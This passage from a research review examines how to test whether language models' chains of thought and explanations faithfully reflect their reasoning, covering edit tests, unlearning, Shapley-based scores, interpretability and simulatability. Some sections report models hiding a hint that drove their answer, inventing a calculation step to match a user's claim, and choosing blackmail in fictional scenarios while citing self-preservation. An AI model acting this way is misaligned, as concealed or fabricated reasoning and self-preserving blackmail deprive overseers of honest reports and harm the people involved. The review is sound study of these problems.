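An explanation can pass these tests and still be false. In the TV problem, the model used a false figure and reached a wrong answer, which counts as a sign of faithfulness. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave open reasoning models a false first step on maths problems. Accuracy typically fell by 3.7% to 11.4%, but Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected, so it would score as the least faithful on Lanham and colleagues' measure.

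A chain can also determine the answer without mentioning what influenced the chain, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found with a professor's hint. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how this effect develops in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They collected chains for 40 questions in which the model followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They then removed the suggestion from the prompt, supplied the first part of each chain and had the model continue from there 100 times.

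The model chose the professor's answer more often when it was given more of the chain. The effect usually built up gradually rather than coming from a single sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the suggestion, so the suggestion may have made it less likely to reconsider. Editing these chains would correctly show that the answer depended on them, even though they never mention the professor.

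### Mistakes that the model corrects

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the chain. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models often recovered from an inserted error by writing something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right". The error clearly affected what the model wrote next, but a test that checks only the final answer can't distinguish this from ignoring the error. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps were inserted, with some of the model's own reasoning between them.

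Von Recum and colleagues found that models expressed less doubt and became less accurate after paraphrasing, which also complicates the paraphrase test. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 8%, and for several models an early rewrite shortened the chain by around 60%. The models probably copied the more confident style and checked their work less, so a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing isn't good evidence that the original wording contained a hidden code.

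Models sometimes correct a mistake without writing anything about it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of four models. In one chain, the error 3 + 4 = 6 led to a conclusion of $20, but the model then ended its reasoning and gave the correct answer, $18.

On a set of simple maths problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models silently corrected the error in 55–78% of cases and openly corrected it in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly much more often. The silent corrections continued on newly written problems, so the models weren't just remembering published answers. They also continued when the researchers hid the original question, which suggests that the models weren't just solving the problem again from the question.

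Phan and colleagues report that models almost never silently corrected their own natural errors, with rates of 1.9% or less. These rates are shares of all problems, including the many on which the reasoning was already right. Among chains that reached a wrong conclusion on the simple problems, the models silently corrected about 5–11%, still far below the rate for inserted errors. One likely reason is that natural errors tend to occur on problems the model can't solve, while the researchers also inserted errors into problems it could solve.

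When a model silently corrects an error inserted into its chain of thought, the edited chain is a poor account of how the model reached its answer. The correction is much weaker evidence about the original chain, which contained no error to correct.

### Edits that the model wouldn't write

An inserted sentence may have little effect because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Macar and colleagues tested this with fictional scenarios in which reasoning models could blackmail someone or expose private information. They added sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. They wrote some of these themselves and took others from a different model or from the same model in another context. The added sentences hardly changed how often the models carried out these actions.

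The researchers then had the model rewrite its reasoning from the same point many times, and kept versions that expressed the intended idea in the model's own words. These had a much larger effect than handwritten sentences, and in some cases stopped the behaviour completely. The immediate difference was smaller in the blackmail scenario, where the model's own sentences changed its plan 67.4% of the time, compared with 64.7% for handwritten ones, so their main advantage seems to be that the change lasted longer.

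A related problem with deleting a sentence is that the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed out of the chain. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Self-preservation appeared in the chain as a reason for the decision, but doesn't seem to have been an important cause of it.

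The method needs many runs (100 for each sentence) and access to the chain. As *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* notes, developers of closed models generally don't let users insert text into a model's thinking, so most of these results come from open models.

### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that neither these tests nor those that change the question measure faithfulness. The tests change some text and check whether the model's outputs are still consistent, but they don't examine the process that produced the answer or the explanation. A model could use one process to answer and another to explain, and still give consistent outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore say the tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for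 faithfulness.

The argument is right about what the tests leave out, but they are a little more informative than it implies. If changing one step changes the answer, the researcher has learned that the step affects the answer, not just that the two pieces of text agree. But the result doesn't show how the network used the step.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. It measures influence with Shapley values, from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the probability of the model's output when that word is added to different selections of the other words. A 50-token prompt has about a quadrillion possible selections, so the method uses a random sample of 101.

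CC-SHAP divides each value by the total size of all the values, so that the contributions to the answer and the explanation are on the same scale. For an explanation with many tokens, it averages the contributions across them. In an invented example, a user asks whether Mercury or Venus is hotter and adds a remark:

| Part of the prompt | Contribution to the answer | Contribution to the explanation |
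|---|---|---|
| "Which is hotter" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "Mercury or Venus?" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "I'm fairly sure it's Venus" | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The score is the cosine similarity of the two columns:

(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (√0.54 × √0.42) ≈ 0.42

The number under each square root is the sum of the squares in one column. Identical columns would score 1. The score here is much lower because the remark contributed the most to the answer but little to the explanation.

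Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, including Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2. In their main results, average scores ranged only from −0.21 to 0.35. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the versions without chat training, and model size made no clear difference.

These low scores don't prove that the explanations were unfaithful. Many words in an explanation only serve grammar or repeat the topic, so even an accurate explanation will draw on different parts of the prompt than a one-word answer does. The highest score went to GPT-2, on a two-option task where it was right 49% of the time. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency too, but argue that it gets closer to the model's internal workings.

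### Removing a step from the model's weights

A model can often reconstruct a fact that a researcher deletes from its chain of thought, because the fact is still in its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove it from the weights. Their method, FUR, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with and without a chain of thought. The researchers keep the question only if both answers are the same.
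2. They split the chain into sentences.
3. For each sentence, they retrain a copy of the model to make the sentence's main words less likely, changing only a part of the network thought to store facts.
4. They ask each copy the question again, without a chain of thought.

Under FUR, a chain counts as faithful if any of the copies gives a different answer. A second score measures how much each sentence mattered by how far unlearning it lowers the probability of the original answer. A drop from 80% to 30%, for example, gives a score of 0.5.

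The researchers tested four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the chains, depending on the model and the questions. In 12 of 16 comparisons, it changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake did. On average, the retrained copies still gave the same answers to at least 94% of other questions from the same set, and their general knowledge scores barely changed, so the retraining had not simply broken them.

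The reasoning often changed along with the answer. When a copy changed its answer both with and without a chain of thought, an AI judge compared its new reasoning with the original. Depending on the model and question set, the new reasoning supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of these cases.

Some answers may have changed because the model was trained to avoid a sentence that states the answer. Chains usually include such a sentence, and unlearning it could make the answer less likely whether or not the reasoning was faithful. In one of the paper's examples, the sentences that mattered included one that stated the answer. Tutek and colleagues also found that answers changed more often when the unlearning was more effective, which fits this explanation as well as it fits theirs, that the chains were generally faithful.

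FUR can also underestimate faithfulness. The unlearning may fail, or it may remove one good reason for the answer while leaving another in the model. Tutek and colleagues therefore describe the score as a lower bound. They also include only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. This excludes every question on which reasoning changed the answer, and those are the cases where the chain matters most.

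People were poor at guessing which reasoning steps affected the model's answer. In ratings of 100 examples, how strongly a step seemed to support the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with how much it affected the answer.

### Evidence from inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to observe the computation directly. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that included the 36 + 59 example, Anthropic identified "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they influenced one another. The researchers could then change a feature to check its role. For instance, when they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

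Looking inside the model gives researchers something to compare the explanation with, which the other tests do not. In the addition example, the model's description of the schoolbook method was partly right, since one path in the network did use the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit.

The researchers also found a chain of thought in which the model worked backwards from a user's answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed in the prompt to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 ÷ 5. The researchers traced the 0.8 to features for the user's answer and the upcoming multiplication, and suppressing those features moved the model away from 0.8. Changing the 0.8 in the text would probably have changed the final answer, so this chain could easily have passed the mistake test despite its invented step.

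These examples show that such explanations occur, but not how often. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools rather than the model. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a reasoning model's chain of thought can run to thousands of words.

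Simpler methods can cover more cases. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would use an external tool. The probes were highly accurate before the model produced its answer, and in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering the activations to push the model towards the opposite decision changed what it did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The model often justified the new decision in its chain of thought instead of resisting it.

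This is stronger evidence than a probe alone because altering the activations changed the decision. However, the artificial change may override reasoning that would normally have affected the decision, and the need for a tool is often obvious from the request. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that in small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, slight changes to the activations at the reasoning tokens could reverse the final answer. A model can therefore favour a decision before it starts writing, and its final answer can still depend on the reasoning it writes afterwards.

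## Testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour, and whether the tests agree

A good explanation should help people predict what a model will do next. If a manager rejects a job applicant for lack of experience, a colleague would expect the manager to reject a similar applicant with even less experience. Researchers can test a language model's explanations the same way. An observer reads the model's answer and explanation, then predicts its answer to a related question. The easier an explanation makes this prediction, the higher its simulatability.

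### An early test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said it wasn't. The explanation was factually correct but would lead readers to predict the wrong answer to the second question.

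The researchers used language models to write follow-up questions for each explanation. People then inferred the model's answer to each question from the explanation, or marked the answer as impossible to infer. Precision is the share of inferable questions on which the model gives the answer people inferred. If people can infer an answer to six questions and the model gives that answer on five, precision is 83%. Generality measures how varied the inferable questions are, and equals one minus their average similarity. An explanation about people not eating meat is more general than one about Muslims not eating pork because it covers more varied questions.

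On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought were no more precise overall than post-hoc explanations. These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because an observer who saw only the original answer would also predict some follow-up answers correctly.

People also rated how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.012, while different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.388. Each precision score is based on a handful of questions, which would weaken any correlation, but a strong link would probably still have shown up. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the models more predictable.

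### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. Their observer predicts the model's answer to a second question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. In both cases, the observer sees the original question and answer. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

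NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. That is a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is 34.7%. In 1,000 predictions, observers would make about 180 errors instead of 275. A score of 100% means that the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0% means that they don't help, and a negative score means that they make predictions worse.

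The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets held records about people, and the models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

For the six sets of records, the second question in each pair came from another record that differed in at most two details. This avoids implausible edits. When the researchers tried Matton and colleagues' method of changing one concept at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The observer also needs to know less about the model's other beliefs when the two questions are similar. For instance, an explanation of why a hummingbird outweighs a pea doesn't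 show how heavy the model thinks a dollar bill is.

The observers were five language models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the observers' average accuracy for some of the models. An explanation counts as "highly misleading" if all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading it.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
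|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

For all 18 models, explanations helped predict behaviour on average, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Average NSG varied more by subject than by model, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

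Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have scored 77.8%, so inconsistency accounts for about a third of the gap between that model's 35.6% and a perfect score.

For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also compared the explanation shown to the user with the full chain of thought. The explanation helped observers more, although it averaged 135 words and the chain of thought averaged 722. Higher reasoning effort made no clear difference for GPT-5.2 and only a small one for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

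Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

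The label "highly misleading" is a little too strong, because the count can include explanations even if the observers would have been wrong without them. Some of the answers may have been hard to predict anyway. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were no more common when the second person differed in sex, race or age, but they were more common when education or occupation differed. This suggests that the explanations often misled because they described the weighing of complicated factors poorly, and not mainly because they concealed social bias.

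### Whether prediction shows faithfulness

An explanation might help an observer predict a model's answer without describing how the model reached it. Without explanations, observers too often expected the answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b, as an observer, wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% of the time with it. Any convincing argument for the original answer might have produced part of this reduction.

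Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family, except Gemini, for which they used both models. They excluded observers related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Difference in percentage points |
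|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were consistently better, but explanations from models in other families provided about 88–95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require special knowledge of the model being explained. The substitute explanations may still have been partly accurate, since two models that give the same answer may weigh the facts similarly.

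The remaining advantage of a model's own explanation is small but real. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. The models disagreed about a second employee, who had been there longer and had more education. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

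Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A simpler possibility is that a model which tends to mention length of service also tends to base its decisions on it. Its explanations would then predict its later answers even if it had no access to how it made the first decision.

An observer can also predict a model's behaviour correctly from a wrong explanation. Suppose a model bases its diagnosis on age but cites cholesterol in its explanation. If the next patient is older and has higher cholesterol, an observer who relies on the explanation will probably predict correctly. Real records contain many such pairs of patients because cholesterol and age often rise together. Artificially changing only the cholesterol would expose the mistake, but realistic questions can miss it.

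A faithful explanation can also fail to predict behaviour. GPT-5.2 may really have applied its principle of inaction to the first dilemma but decided the second on other grounds. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights would be a perfectly faithful account of its decisions, but people couldn't use them to predict anything.

### When people make the predictions

People may benefit much less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they saw explanations.

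Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, but it didn't.

Language models improved much more in the same study. On average, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Part of this improvement may have come from the models making more predictions. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than guessing, probably because it could decline to predict and lost credit when it did.

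Mayne and colleagues used only language models as observers, so their results don't show that explanations help people by 11–37%. The stronger observers also gained less from the explanations, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 4.8 points and Qwen3-32B's by 11.9.

### What different tests would conclude about one explanation

Suppose a user asks whether Mercury or Venus is hotter and adds, "I'm fairly sure it's Venus." The remark leads the model to look for reasons in favour of Venus. Its explanation says that Venus has a thick atmosphere that traps heat, but doesn't mention the user's remark. The model then answers "Venus", whereas it would have answered "Mercury" without the written reason.

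| Test | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Change the remark to favour Mercury | The answer changes, but the explanation doesn't mention the remark | Unfaithful |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes | Faithful |
| Unlearn the fact about the atmosphere | The test doesn't apply, because the model answers differently with and without its reasoning | None |
| Predict the answer to "Is Venus hotter than Earth?" | The observer expects "yes", and the model says "yes" | Helpful |
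| Predict the original answer if the user favours Mercury | The observer expects "Venus", and the model says "Mercury" | Misleading |

These results can all be correct. The reasoning produced the answer but hid why the model had looked for those particular reasons. Whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour depends on which question the model is asked next.

### Studies that ran several tests

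*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that tests of faithfulness can disagree. The researchers took chains of thought that had failed the hint test by not mentioning the hint, then ran two other tests on them. Replacing the chain with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with one type of hint. When the researchers unlearned individual steps, at least half of that model's testable chains counted as faithful. Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern, doing better on the replacement test and worse on the unlearning test.

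The language model that checked for mentions of the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. The researchers therefore repeated the other two tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

Other comparisons also found weak agreement:

- *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to explanations for the common-sense questions in ECQA. They disagreed on 48% of cases on average, ranging from 36% for Mistral 7B to 54% for Llama 70B. Two coin flips would disagree half the time, although the rate expected by chance depends on how often each measure passes an explanation.
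- *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared a new measure, based on features inside the network, with existing ones. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, its correlation was about 0.10 with tests that change the text, 0.25 with unlearning and 0.30 with a measure based on the network's internal circuits. This was a small check on a single model.

Results agree much more closely when researchers vary only the details of one test. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored each change to the reasoning in three ways, and all the correlations between the scores were at least 0.67. Mayne and colleagues' five observers also ranked the 18 models similarly, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. These findings show that each test gives fairly stable results, but not that different tests measure the same thing.

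The choice of test can reverse the conclusion about model size. Larger models did better on Siegel and colleagues' test but usually worse on Lanham and colleagues', and Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear effect of size. In Mayne and colleagues' test, NSG rose with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. The tests agree more about which subjects produce less faithful explanations. Matton and colleagues found that explanations were less faithful on questions involving social bias, which fits the low NSG on moral dilemmas.

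Researchers can check the tests by running them on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes editing models to construct pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful. A test's "diagnosticity" is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

### The dispute over what explanations are good for

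Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. Their strongest argument is that the network computes many things in parallel, while text has to describe them one after another. A model working out 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer, recognise the numbers from the 8 times table and do the division, all at once. A written explanation usually describes only one of these routes, and the model may still reach the same answer if researchers block that route. Much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

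They also found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 medical papers. To show the danger, they imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a fixed sign, while its chain of thought reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trusted this explanation would look for the wrong fault.

The main reply is that a summary can leave out most of a process and still be informative. Someone who knows that a model gives most weight to an employee's length of service can predict many of its decisions without knowing how the network represents it. Mayne and colleagues' results support this. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for communication and object only to relying on them without further checks, while an NSG of at most 37% leaves at least 63% of the observers' errors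 in place. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind co-wrote both.

Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise faithfulness tests, many of which change the input and attribute any change in the answer to the edit. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and even removing a comma can affect the result. Deleting the important words may not work either, because a model can still guess a review's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it.

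Better experiments can address much of this criticism. Repeating each question many times, as Matton and colleagues did, separates a real effect from random variation. Researchers can also measure the effect of irrelevant edits, as Phi-CCT does. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model cites a word but gives the same answer without it, that is some evidence against the explanation. Their criticism is strongest against tests that run each question only once.

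One paper proposes judging explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. A medical model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. This is sensible, because the doctor can check the evidence whether or not it determined the model's answer. But the paper also claims that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is too strong for this use. Above all, the doctor needs the evidence to be true and reasonably complete. Faithfulness matters more to an engineer trying to find out why the model made a mistake.

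The best argument for Mayne and colleagues' approach is that it can keep working as models improve. Even a very capable model should change its answer when relevant facts change, whereas hint tests become less informative when models stop following hints. Hint tests are still useful for now, since hints often changed the answers of the open-weight models that Young tested.

A particular explanation may be unreliable even when explanations improve predictions on average. On the moral dilemmas, explanations from six of the 18 models made the observers' predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B's NSG was −30.4%. Mayne and colleagues also note that their tasks gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open whether explanations would still help observers if a model had one.
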